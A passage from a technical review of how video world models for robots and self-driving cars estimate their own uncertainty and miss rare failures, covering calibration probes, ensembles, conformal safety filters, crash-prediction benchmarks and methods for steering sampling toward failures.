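C3 adds a small network, called a probe, to a video diffusion model. The probe receives the activations of the model's second-to-last layer, together with the actions and the noise level. For each number in the compressed video, it outputs a confidence $\hat{q}$ between 0 and 1. If $\hat{x}$ is the generated number and $x^*$ is the one from the real recording, the probe has to predict

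$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat{x} - x^*| \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\hat{q}$ is the estimated probability that the error is no larger than a threshold $\varepsilon$. Generating a full video for every training example would be slow, so training uses the error of a single denoising prediction and rescales the threshold to match. Training the probe doesn't change the video model.

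Each training example shows only whether one prediction was accurate, but the probe has to learn a probability. This works if the loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score, $(\hat{q} - y)^2$, is an example. If the true probability is $p$, its expected value is

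$$p(1-\hat{q})^2 + (1-p)\hat{q}^2 = (\hat{q}-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $\hat{q} = p$. With $p = 0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a report of 1 has a penalty of 0.30. The absolute error $|\hat{q} - y|$ is not proper. It would give the honest report a penalty of 0.42 and the report of 1 only 0.30, so it would train the probe to exaggerate.

The three variants of C3 differ in how they treat the threshold:

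| Variant | Prediction for each latent value | Training loss | Correlation of confidence with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale | Chance that the error is below one preset threshold | Brier score | −0.37 |
| Multi-class | Chance that the error falls in each of several ranges | Cross-entropy | −0.13 |
| Continuous-scale | Chance that the error is below any threshold the user chooses | Brier score or binary cross-entropy | −0.17 |

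Cross-entropy is also a strictly proper scoring rule. The correlations between confidence and error are for Bridge, a dataset of WidowX robot arm recordings from 24 environments. They should be negative, because error should fall as confidence rises. The multi-class variant at first had a positive correlation because large errors were too rare for it to learn those ranges well. Its figure in the table comes from an analysis limited to errors up to 0.2.

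C3 displays its confidence scores as a heatmap video in which red marks low confidence. It makes the heatmap by encoding solid red, green and blue clips into the model's latent space, blending them according to the confidence at each point, and decoding the blend. In one clip, the heatmap is red where a green object appears from nowhere in the gripper as the robot reaches for a pot. In another, it is red behind the robot's arm, where the camera's view is blocked.

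### How well C3's scores hold up

If the confidence scores are calibrated, about 70% of the values with confidence 0.7 should be accurate. Mei, Yin and colleagues sorted the scores into 20 bins $B_m$ and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $n$ is the total number of scores. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. All three variants had low errors on Bridge, with the fixed-scale one lowest on ECE. On DROID, the more varied dataset behind Ctrl-World, the continuous-scale variant had an ECE of 0.073 and an MCE of 0.174. The confidence was therefore off by about 7 percentage points on average and by 17 in the worst bin.

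They also tested C3 on a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen altered to differ from the training data. They recorded ten trajectories for each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects, and an object such as a towel or soft toy attached to the gripper. The ECE was 0.0998 and the MCE was 0.171, only slightly worse than on familiar scenes. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 50 trajectories on one robot, and the theoretical argument for calibration applies only to data like the training data.

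Low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful scores. A probe that gave every value the same confidence, equal to the overall share of accurate values, would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't locate any errors. The correlations in the table show that C3 does only modestly better than this. A simple alternative is to generate the video several times and use the variance at each point as the uncertainty. In a direct comparison, this variance had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than the −0.36 for C3's confidence. C3 is faster, though, because it needs only one generation.

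C3 measures the chance that one sample matches what happened, so it combines both kinds of uncertainty. A perfect model of a fair coin would show heads in half its videos, and each video would have a 50% chance of matching the real toss. An ideal probe would therefore give low confidence to the face of the coin in every video, and more training data would not raise that confidence. The red area behind the robot's arm may be a similar case, because the camera can't show what is there.

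This is a problem for anyone looking for rare failures, because discarding low-confidence videos can remove realistic examples of them. If the coffee bag spills one time in ten, a perfectly realistic video of a spill has only a 10% chance of matching a given trial. An ideal probe would therefore give low confidence to the spilled beans and high confidence to the intact bag.

The same problem can affect scores used in training. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to rate how unreliable each eight-frame piece of generated robot video is, mostly by comparing generated pieces with recordings. A realistic outcome that differs from the recording would therefore also tend to get a poor rating. The method reduced the reward for actions in poorly rated pieces. After training on generated video, the robot policy's average success rate in simulation was 63.7%, compared with 48.7%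 before and 60.9% with the best competing method.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a predicted state could follow from the current one at all. It trains a denoiser on real transitions and measures how large a correction the denoiser makes to a prediction. A large correction suggests that the predicted state is impossible. In two maze-like environments, the detector's AUROC was up to 0.80, meaning that it rated a wrong prediction as more suspect than a correct one up to 80% of the time. But both environments are deterministic, so the tests do not show whether the method can distinguish a rare state from an impossible one.

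### Ensembles and their cost

The ten networks in the earlier example form an ensemble, a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Each network starts from different random weights, and their predictions tend to match where the data determines the answer and differ elsewhere. Zidan and colleagues note that some systems use these differences to choose where to explore next, while others use them to penalise risky plans.

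Ensembles of large video models require a lot of computing resources. Five copies of Vista would have 12.5 billion parameters and need five training runs, and each copy would have to generate enough clips to estimate its own outcome frequencies. In *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, Berry, Brando and Meger (2024) built ensembles of image diffusion models with 196,608 output values, and described the number of parameters as a challenge even at that size.

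Gupta and colleagues' method, FLARE, is designed to estimate uncertainty without training several networks. It estimates how far the weights could change without fitting the training data much worse, then calculates how those changes would affect the generated sample at each denoising step. To save computation, it uses only a random subset of the weights. On a toy dataset with nine separate clusters, FLARE gave high uncertainty to samples that fell between clusters, where there was no data, whereas an earlier method based on overall sample variability gave them low uncertainty. The main experiments used synthetic time series, which are very different from video.

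### Keeping a robot out of unfamiliar situations

Ensembles take much less compute for world models that predict compact latent codes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used one in Carnegie Mellon University's UNISafe system. They illustrate why a robot needs it with a simulated car that must avoid a forbidden region. The world model's training data contains no examples of a car entering that region. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the car jumps to a safe place in the prediction. A planner that relied on this prediction would classify driving in as safe.

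UNISafe trains $K$ small networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian $\hat{f}^k$ over the next latent code. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{f}^k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(\hat{f}^k)$$

If all the networks predict the same wide Gaussian, the score is zero, because they all predict the same randomness in the outcome. If five networks predict Gaussians of equal width that don't overlap, the score is ln 5, about 1.61.

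The system then needs a threshold above which it calls a situation out-of-distribution (OOD). Conformal prediction sets this threshold from held-out data. Given $n$ held-out scores and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 99 held-out scores and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th smallest score. A new example from the same source is equally likely to fall at any rank, so its score is guaranteed at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of being at or below the threshold. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same technique to decide when a robot should switch to a backup controller to avoid spilling a bottle.

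UNISafe calculates one score per trajectory because steps within a trajectory depend on each other. Its held-out data contains only familiar trajectories, so the guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit how many unfamiliar situations the system will miss.

Crossing the threshold counts as a failure, just like knocking over a block. UNISafe works out from which states the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure, and a backup policy takes over when a proposed action would leave too little margin. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested this in simulation on a robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, over 1,000 starting positions:

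| Safety system | Safe success | Failure | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The version in the last row, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, had slightly fewer failures but much more often stopped the robot from finishing. UNISafe also reduced tower collapses when a real robot played Jenga. It doesn't guarantee safety, since the world model can be wrong even in familiar situations. It also relies on Gaussian predictions, which may fit poorly when an action can have several distinct outcomes.

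A conformal threshold can also stop being valid when the robot starts behaving differently. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this on 192 recorded transitions from a real robot arm, using a world model that predicts image features. They calibrated error thresholds that should have covered 90% of cases. When they changed the mix of actions to favour larger movements, coverage fell to 55%. Giving more weight to the calibration examples that resembled the new mix restored coverage to 91%. But this correction requires the new actions to appear in the calibration data, and it assumes that the same action still leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

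### Surprise after the event

Another warning sign is a gap between what the model predicts and what the sensors then record. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues measure this gap, or surprise, in DreamerV3 as the divergence between its predicted latent code and the code it computes after receiving the new observation. In driving simulations, surprise rose as they added noise to the sensors, so they used it to find and ignore faulty sensors. This method can't judge an imagined future in advance, because there is no real observation to compare it with. It may also mistake a real but rare event, such as a spill, for a sensor fault.

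### Using the warnings in a search for failures

All these tools assess existing predictions. A tester can use them to find out that a clip's depiction of the gripper is unreliable, or that a planned motion is unlike anything in the training data. The tools don't generate a spill if none of the clips shows one.

They can, however, limit a search for bad outcomes. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) presents LUCID, a system that does this. In one example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, and the egg may flip depending on how much oil is on the spatula. LUCID searches for the worst next state the world model could predict, but the altered prediction must stay close to the original and pass an OOD check. Conformal prediction calibrates these limits. Without them, the search could find impossible disasters and make safe actions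 look dangerous. On a real robot arm, a safety filter built this way reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

LUCID works on compact world models that output a probability distribution over the next latent code, and its search can alter that distribution directly. Vista and Ctrl-World output only samples, so a search for failures in their videos has to change how the samples are drawn.

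## Do its sampled futures contain enough failures?

If 20 generated clips of a plan show no failure, the failure may be too rare to appear in so few clips, or the model may give it a lower probability than it has in reality. Generating more clips solves only the first problem.

### Too few clips, or too little probability

An event with probability $p$ under the model is absent from $K$ independent clips with probability $(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 20$, a tester would see no failure $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs 299 clips, which would take Vista five to ten hours to generate. Twenty clips without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because this would happen about 5% of the time even if the failure had a probability of 14% under the model.

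Suppose a bag of coffee beans spills in 10% of real drops, but the model generates a spill in only 0.1% of clips. A sample of twenty clips would contain no spills 98% of the time. Ten thousand clips would contain about ten spills, which would give the tester a precise estimate that is a hundred times too low.

Detecting this second problem requires real outcomes. One way is to use scenes in which the failure was almost certain. A good model should show the failure in nearly every clip of these scenes, so even one clip per scene is informative if there are enough scenes.

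### One hundred real crashes

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, takes this approach. Datasets of routine driving contain almost no collisions, partly because the drivers who record them usually react to danger in time. The researchers use "survivorship bias" to mean that a model trained on these recordings learns what follows a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases that ended well.

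The researchers chose 100 dashcam recordings from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Each recording ends in a collision involving the car carrying the camera (the ego car). The researchers started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and gave each model one frame and the ego car's recorded path, but no information about how anyone else would move. Each model generated one clip per scene at each starting point, or 400 clips per model. People who didn't know which model had made each clip then labelled whether it showed a collision.

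The test compared Vista, GEM (another driving model), and the researchers' own neutral world model, which they trained on videos of both accidents and routine driving. The table also shows how often each model generated a collision for clips of safe driving.

| Model | Collisions imagined 0.5 s before impact | 95% interval | False collisions, 50 safe MM-AU clips | False collisions, 100 nuScenes clips |
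|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 5–16% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 7–20% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 78–91% | 8% | at most 1% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. Vista and GEM generated even fewer collisions when the prediction started earlier. These results are for the released version of Vista, not the one that Seo and colleagues trained further on dashcam collisions.

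With one clip per scene, the test measures only the average collision rate across scenes. Vista's 9% could mean that every scene had a 9% chance of producing a collision, or that 9% of scenes always produced one and the rest never did. Drawing 20 clips per scene would reveal at least one collision in about 85% of scenes in the first case, but still in only 9% of scenes in the second, where more sampling would not help.

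### How the models avoided the crash

The researchers sorted the collision-free clips from the 0.5-second start by why no crash happened. With both Vista and GEM, the ego car most often left its given path, for example by slowing or stopping before the conflict. In another common group, the gap never closed because the other vehicle matched the ego car's speed or because the scene froze or degraded. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the remaining collision-free clips, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished.

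In one recording, a van crosses in front of the ego car and the two collide. Vista made the van disappear, while GEM brought the ego car to a stop. In another, the ego car runs into the car ahead. Vista had the two cars move in step, and GEM had the car ahead accelerate away. The neutral world model generated the collision both times.

These errors have different causes. If another car accelerates away, Vista has predicted traffic wrongly. If the ego car stops when its path continues, Vista has failed to follow the plan, and if the scene freezes, it has failed to generate a usable video. Counting all of these as missed collisions makes sense for planning, since each one makes a dangerous plan look safe, but only some of Vista's 91 misses are evidence that it tends to predict that other drivers will avoid accidents.

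### Training on accidents

Like Vista, the neutral world model starts from Stable Video Diffusion. Its training set has 7,700 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of routine city driving, and 7,939 from MM-AU, 6,194 of which show crashes. Because most driving is straight, the researchers repeated every clip of a turn five times. Crash clips then made up 41% of the training examples.

They also changed the training loss. A collision often occupies a small part of the picture, so the ordinary loss mostly depends on how well the model reproduces the road, buildings and sky. In the second stage of training, they multiplied the squared error of each latent value by

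$$W = 1 + q\bar{A}$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the frame has boxes marking the surrounding road users and 0 otherwise. To get $\bar{A}$, they encoded a picture of the boxes and a blank picture, squared the difference, and scaled the result so that, in each latent channel, its squares sum to 1 across the whole clip. The background keeps a weight of 1, and small road users get a larger weight per cell than large ones. If the boxes covered 400 cells evenly, each cell would have a weight of $1 + 1/\sqrt{400} = 1.05$, so by this formula the change is mild.

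The researchers tested the loss's separate effect only on how closely generated vehicles and pedestrians follow user-specified motion, and they did not train a version of the same model without accident videos. The models behind the jump from 9% to 86% differ in their data, loss, sampler settings and familiarity with dashcam footage. The accident videos are the most likely cause of the jump, but the test doesn't isolate their effect.

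A model trained on so many crashes might generate them even from safe footage. The safe MM-AU clips test for this because they look like the accident footage. The neutral world model generated collisions from four of the 50 clips (8%), so it was not simply responding to the look of dashcam video. With so few clips, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

Because real crashes are rare, even a model with a low false-collision rate can generate more false collisions than correct ones. Suppose one routine moment in 1,000 leads to a crash, and the model generates a collision for 86% of the moments that lead to a crash and 1% of the others. It would generate about twelve false collisions for every correct one.

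### Would a perfect model score 100%?

The researchers chose the scenes because they ended in collisions. Two seconds before impact, another driver might still have braked in time, so a calibrated model should generate some clips in which that happens.

Suppose that 900 tense moments each have a 1% chance of ending in a crash, and another 100 each have a 50% chance. On average, nine of the first group and 50 of the second will crash. If someone collects those 59 scenes and gives them to a perfect model, the expected share of clips with a crash is

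$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{9 \times 0.01 + 50 \times 0.5}{59} \approx 43\%$$

where $p$ is the crash probability of each moment. A model that scored 100% here would greatly overstate the risk. The perfect model would also imagine a crash in 3.6% of the moments that ended safely, so some "false" collisions are correct predictions of risk.

This matters less half a second before impact. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time, which leaves little chance for anyone to react. The true probability of a collision should be high in most of these scenes, so 9% and 12% are clearly too low. For the earlier starting points, nobody knows what the right score is.

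The single input frame lowers the right score further. It shows where the other vehicles are but not how fast they are moving, which is why Vista was designed to accept up to three frames. From one frame, a model often can't tell whether the car ahead is braking or keeping pace, so it may be reasonable to predict that the gap never closes.

The recorded path, however, may reveal the crash. Each clip lasts about four seconds, and the path consists of four positions, the first about 0.8 seconds in. When the prediction starts 0.5 seconds before impact, all four positions come after the crash. A sudden stop or swerve may be a strong hint to a model trained on thousands of crashes, while a model trained on routine driving might treat the same stop as ordinary braking. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would weaken this hint but not necessarily remove it. A useful control would replace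 each path with the one the car would have followed without the impact.

Guidance may raise the neutral model's score too. Its sampler amplifies the difference between the neutral model and the original Stable Video Diffusion model, with a scale that rises from 1 to 9 over the clip. The researchers ran Vista at a scale of 2.5 and GEM at 1.5. Because guidance changes the odds of each outcome, the 86% may differ from the model's learned probability.

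### Choosing between two plans

The Wisconsin researchers also used the models to choose between plans. This is a better test in one respect, because a planned path contains no trace of what happened after a crash. For each of two plans, a model generated one clip from the current camera frame, and a program scored it:

$$R = S \cdot \frac{5M + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

$M$ is the safety margin, which depends on how long the ego car stays more than a metre from other road users. $P$ is progress, $C$ is comfort, and all the terms range from 0 to 1. $S$ is 1 unless another road user comes within half a metre. If that happens $t$ seconds into the four-second clip, $S$ is $0.5 \times t/4$, so a near-contact after one second cuts the whole score to an eighth. The program finds other road users by running an object detector on the generated video, so a plan gets a better score if a pedestrian vanishes from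 the video.

The first test used 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM. In each scene, two driving policies had each proposed a plan, and the benchmark's own evaluator rated one plan above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Each policy had the better plan in exactly half the scenes. Plans chosen with Vista had an average benchmark score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for plans chosen with the neutral world model. Always picking the better plan would have scored 0.959, and picking at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58. The scores imply that the neutral model led to the better plan in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes, and Vista in 58% to 66%.

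One clip per plan can easily miss a failure. If a plan has a 30% chance of causing a collision, even a perfectly calibrated model will show a safe outcome in 70% of its clips. The selected scenes also provide little evidence about the benefit in ordinary driving, where two policies will often propose equally good plans.

The second test used recordings from a research van on a controlled route in Wisconsin. In each of six trials, someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path while a safety operator drove. The trials differed in snow, the dummy's clothing, and whether the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. For each trial, the researchers took five frames from before the crossing and five from when the operator was braking, and counted the operator's action as correct.

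| Stage | Correct action | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (30 frames) | Keep driving | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing (30 frames) | Brake | 30% | 100% |

The neutral world model had not trained on any footage from the van. All three of its errors were in the last frame before a crossing began, where it favoured braking slightly early. A rule of always braking would have scored zero in the first stage, so caution alone does not explain the model's results. In Vista's clips, the dummy sometimes stayed at a constant distance from the moving van.

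These results make it unlikely that the neutral model's advantage comes entirely from paths recorded after a crash. But the 60 frames come from only six trials, all at low speed, and the frames within a trial are similar. The model also never controlled the van, and it takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second clip, which is far too slow for driving.

### What a calibration test would compare

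If a driving model is calibrated, then among the moments for which 20% of its clips show a collision, about 20% should end in a real collision.

This test needs many traffic moments but only one real outcome for each, so no moment has to be replayed. It needs several generated clips per moment, because one clip can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%. It also needs crashes and safe outcomes in their natural proportions, or known weights that correct for extra crashes. The Wisconsin test has one clip per scene and no such weights, so it can detect a severe lack of collisions but can't establish calibration. At 23 seconds per clip, generating 50 clips for each of 1,000 moments would take about 13 days on one graphics processor.

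A simulation can replay the same moment. Seo and colleagues built a simple one in which a car's steering has a 20% chance of reversing at every step. They used it to identify which action sequences could take the car into a forbidden circle. A tester could also run each sequence thousands of times to measure how often the car enters the circle, then compare that rate with the share of a model's clips that show failures.

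### Do robots succeed too often in world models?

Robotics researchers already make a coarser version of this comparison by running a policy in both a world model and a reference environment, then comparing the success rates. If the world model leaves out failures, the success rate in it should be too high.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared a policy's success rate in generated videos with its success rate in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, and found errors in both directions. They had trained their video model partly on trials of the policy they were testing, and its success rate in the generated videos was too low on all four groups of tasks. When they added random noise to the policy's actions, it failed almost every time in the simulator, but its success rate in the generated videos was much too high. GPT-4o judged success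 in the generated videos. It almost never mistook a failure for a success in ordinary simulator videos, so the judge is probably not the main reason for the overestimate.

Choromanski and colleagues had people score videos generated by the Veo simulator and found that policies succeeded less often in them than in reality, both in familiar scenes and in scenes edited to include new objects or backgrounds. The simulator still ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, so a developer could use it to choose between them but not to predict how often the chosen one would fail. Contact with small objects was hard to simulate, so attempts that would succeed in reality could fail in the simulator. Guo and colleagues likewise found that Ctrl-World underestimated success on a real robot arm.

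*DreamTrue* (2026) reports the opposite result for Ctrl-World. Across 240 episodes with simulated two-armed robots, the imagined success rate was 5.4 percentage points too high. The gap is small because opposite errors partly cancelled out. Ctrl-World imagined the wrong outcome in 39 episodes, showing success in 26 that failed and failure in 13 that succeeded.

Adding failures to the training data can make a world model less likely to generate a success where the real attempt failed. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Ctrl-World further on expert demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus a policy's own trials, which included many failures. They then replayed 50 recorded clips of contact with objects, 20 of which had ended in failure. The demonstration-only copy generated a success in 11 of those 20, and the copy also trained on the policy's trials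 did so in only one. Of the 30 real successes, the first copy reproduced 28 and the second 26.

| Test | Success rate in the reference | Imagined success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues, familiar policy, easiest tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Quevedo and colleagues, familiar policy, hardest tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Quevedo and colleagues, policy with a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| *DreamTrue*, Ctrl-World | 40% | 45% |
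| *VLAW*, expert demonstrations only | 60% | 78% |
| *VLAW*, with the policy's own trials | 60% | 54% |

The direction of the error depends partly on how good the policy is. Let $s$ be its real success rate, $h$ the chance that a real success also appears as a success in the model, and $f$ the chance that a real failure appears as a success. The imagined success rate is then

$$\hat{s} = s\,h + (1-s)\,f$$

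For the copy trained only on expert demonstrations, $h$ was 28/30 and $f$ was 11/20. At those values, the model would overrate any policy whose real success rate is below 89% and underrate any better one. It can therefore underrate a good policy even if it represents failures poorly, so one has to look at $f$ separately.

$f$ can also change with the actions. On the hardest tasks in the table, the results imply that $f$ was at most 30% for the familiar policy and at least 45% for the noisy one. These estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 10 to 15 percentage points, but they suggest that the model was more likely to turn a failure into a success when the actions were unfamiliar.

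Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which the model shows success. To measure it, they alter successful actions in ways that should cause failure, such as weakening the grip or releasing an object early. They find the bias widespread across 12 model configurations and blame it on training data dominated by successful demonstrations.

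However, altered actions don't always fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the same kinds of alterations and ran the altered sequences in a simulator. In one set, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. A test that counts every imagined success after an alteration as an error can therefore greatly overstate the bias.

Xu and colleagues tested predictions for a real robot arm moving a cup, using only sequences that they had seen fail. They counted a prediction as success-like if its final images were closer to a recording of success than to the real failure. A version of Ctrl-World trained further on successes alone made success-like predictions for 27 of the 30 sequences. After training that included verified failures, this fell to 10. Human raters judged fewer predictions successful than the automatic measure suggested. For the first 15 sequences, they judged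 eight successful before the failure training and none after it, compared with 13 and six by the automatic measure.

A model can also become less optimistic by predicting failure for everything. Xu and colleagues tested a second model, which outputs a success score, on a group of long tasks. It rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures.

The type of failure used for training also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of this second model on 140 ordinary failures of a policy, and another on 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. The average score for successful actions was only 0.014 higher than for failing ones after training on ordinary failures, compared with 0.124 higher after training on altered demonstrations. The altered demonstrations begin exactly like successes before going wrong, which may help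 the model learn which actions cause failure, but the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

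## What ways are there to steer sampling toward a failure?

A model that has learned what a spill looks like may still show one in only a few clips out of a hundred. Steering changes how a tester draws the clips, so that more of them show the failure. Seo and colleagues write the aim as two nested searches:

$$\mathbf{a}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}} \; \max_{\epsilon} \; C\big(f_\theta(\epsilon, \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a})\big)$$

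The criterion $C$ measures how much of the unwanted outcome a video shows. For each plan $\mathbf{a}$, the inner search looks for the starting noise that produces the highest-scoring video. The outer search then picks the plan whose highest score is lowest. If $C$ counts spilled beans, the worst video might score 30 for the high release and 0 for the low release, so the robot should choose the low release.

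The inner search needs limits because a Gaussian gives some density to every noise vector, including vectors unlike any the network was trained on, which it turns into nonsense. Seo and colleagues therefore count only outcomes that the model's learned distribution supports.

Even with that limit, the formula doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. Suppose one plan spills a single bean in half of all trials, and another spills two beans once in 10,000 trials. The formula ranks the first plan higher, although that plan loses far more beans on average. In traffic, another driver could swerve into almost any path, so the worst future for every plan may be a crash. The formula then can't rank the plans.

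### A softer aim

The alternative is to keep drawing videos at random, but from a distribution that favours high scores:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{C(x)}{a}\right), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{C(x)}{a}\right)\right]$$

This is the tilted distribution. $p(x)$ is the model's own density for the video $x$, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. The constant $a$ (unrelated to the plan $\mathbf{a}$) controls how much the score counts. A large $a$ leaves the model's distribution almost unchanged. As $a$ approaches zero, the samples concentrate on the highest-scoring videos the model can generate, which is the worst case again.

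If $C$ is 1 for a spill and 0 otherwise, the share of spills changes as follows:

| Constant $a$ | Spill has 10% probability under the model | Spill has 0.1% probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Tilting keeps a spill with zero probability at zero for every $a$. It also preserves the relative odds of videos with equal scores, so ordinary spills remain more common than freakish ones. A search for the single worst video does not favor ordinary spills in this way.

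The right value of $a$ depends on how rare the failure is, which the tester usually doesn't know. Half the samples show a spill at $a \approx 0.46$ if the spill's original probability is 10%, and at $a \approx 0.14$ if it is 0.1%. The samples can also change abruptly as the steering strength varies. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which the target distribution favoured images of the digit 1 and the reward favoured the digit 6. The samples switched from one digit to the other around a single critical value of the steering strength.

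### Writing the danger into the conditions

The easiest way to get a failure is to ask for it, for example in a text prompt. SeeDance-2.0 generated far more dice rolls of two when the prompt requested them. Asking only works if the model accepts a description of the outcome. Vista's commands, such as "turn left", control the car carrying the camera, so they can't make a pedestrian step into the road.

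Some driving models let the user prescribe how other road users move. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the neutral world model accepts a box for each chosen road user in each future frame. The encoder turns a drawing of the boxes into latents, and an added branch of the network feeds these into the generation process. During training, the researchers removed the boxes from a random frame onward, so the model also works with boxes for only part of a clip or with none. They didn't use boxes in the model's collision tests.

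To test this control, the researchers ran STRIVE, a tool that generates dangerous traffic situations, on 158 nuScenes scenes. For each scene, STRIVE produced a path that sends a vehicle or pedestrian into conflict with the camera car, and a matching solution that avoids the conflict. The researchers compared how far the boxes moved sideways from their recorded positions with how far the road users moved in the generated videos. A perfect match would give a fitted line with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.96 for vehicles and 0.84 for pedestrians, so when a pedestrian's boxes shift by 50 pixels, the generated pedestrian shifts by roughly 42. The points lay close to the fitted lines, so the shortfall for pedestrians is systematic. A pedestrian whose boxes only just reach the car's path might stop short of it in the video.

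The researchers themselves point out that the danger in this test is prescribed rather than imagined. With $B$ for the motion of the other road users, the probability of a crash is

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \mathbf{a}) = \sum_B P(\text{crash} \mid B, \mathbf{a})\, P(B \mid \mathbf{a})$$

The model generates what follows from $B$, including details such as crumpled bodywork and a shaking camera. But the user chose $B$, so the clips are no evidence that $B$ is likely under the model. If a swerve leads to a crash in every clip but happens in only one in a million drives, it adds just one in a million to the probability of a crash per drive.

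The same paper mentions recent diffusion models that generate realistic crash videos. These models don't take the camera car's planned path as input, so they can't show which of two plans would have avoided the crash. Driving world models do take planned actions into account, and the paper includes a 2026 Waymo model in this category.

### Searching over actions

Another approach leaves the noise random and searches for actions whose results the world model predicts badly. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversary to choose such actions in Minecraft. The adversary plays the real game, and the world model generates video for the same actions. The score combines the difference between the two videos' latents, the difference in their visible motion, and a term that lowers the priority of cases the model has since learned. Reinforcement learning then makes the adversary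 choose high-scoring actions more often. The world model trains on an equal mix of the cases the adversary finds and recordings of human players, and the cycle repeats.

An adversary rewarded only for errors could play in ways that no person would. Güzel and colleagues therefore make it pay for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which learned from videos of human play:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{score}] - c\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

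Suppose a strange habit raises the adversary's score by 2 and has a divergence of 3. At $c = 0.5$ the penalty is 1.5, so the habit still brings a net gain of 0.5, but at $c = 1$ the penalty is 3 and the habit lowers the total. Something similar happened in the experiments at $c = 0.5$, where the adversary learned to whip the camera around about twice as fast as it did under stronger penalties. This raised the prediction error but exposed few useful gaps in what the model had learned.

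The method did improve the model when the penalties were stronger. On three building tasks that the model had not trained on, the average error in visible motion fell from 28.2 to 24.6. However, a control trained for equally long on ordinary play by the reference policy reached 25.6, so most of that gain came from extra training. The error in the latents fell from 0.651 to 0.629, while the control only reduced it to 0.645. Güzel and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

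This search finds the model's prediction errors, whether or not the robot fails. A motion would score equally well if the model wrongly predicted a spill or missed a real one. Each score also requires the motion's real outcome, which can be obtained safely in Minecraft, but a robot would have to carry out each motion.

One could instead search for actions whose predicted outcome is bad, without using any real outcomes. That might show that a dangerous plan exists, but the tester wants to know whether a particular plan is dangerous. The search also tends to take the model into states absent from its training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) argues that this happens in gradient searches over actions, and that the model's errors compound in those states. The outer search in the min-max formula has the same weakness, since it can pick a plan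 because the model wrongly predicts that it is safe.

### Keeping the worst of many samples

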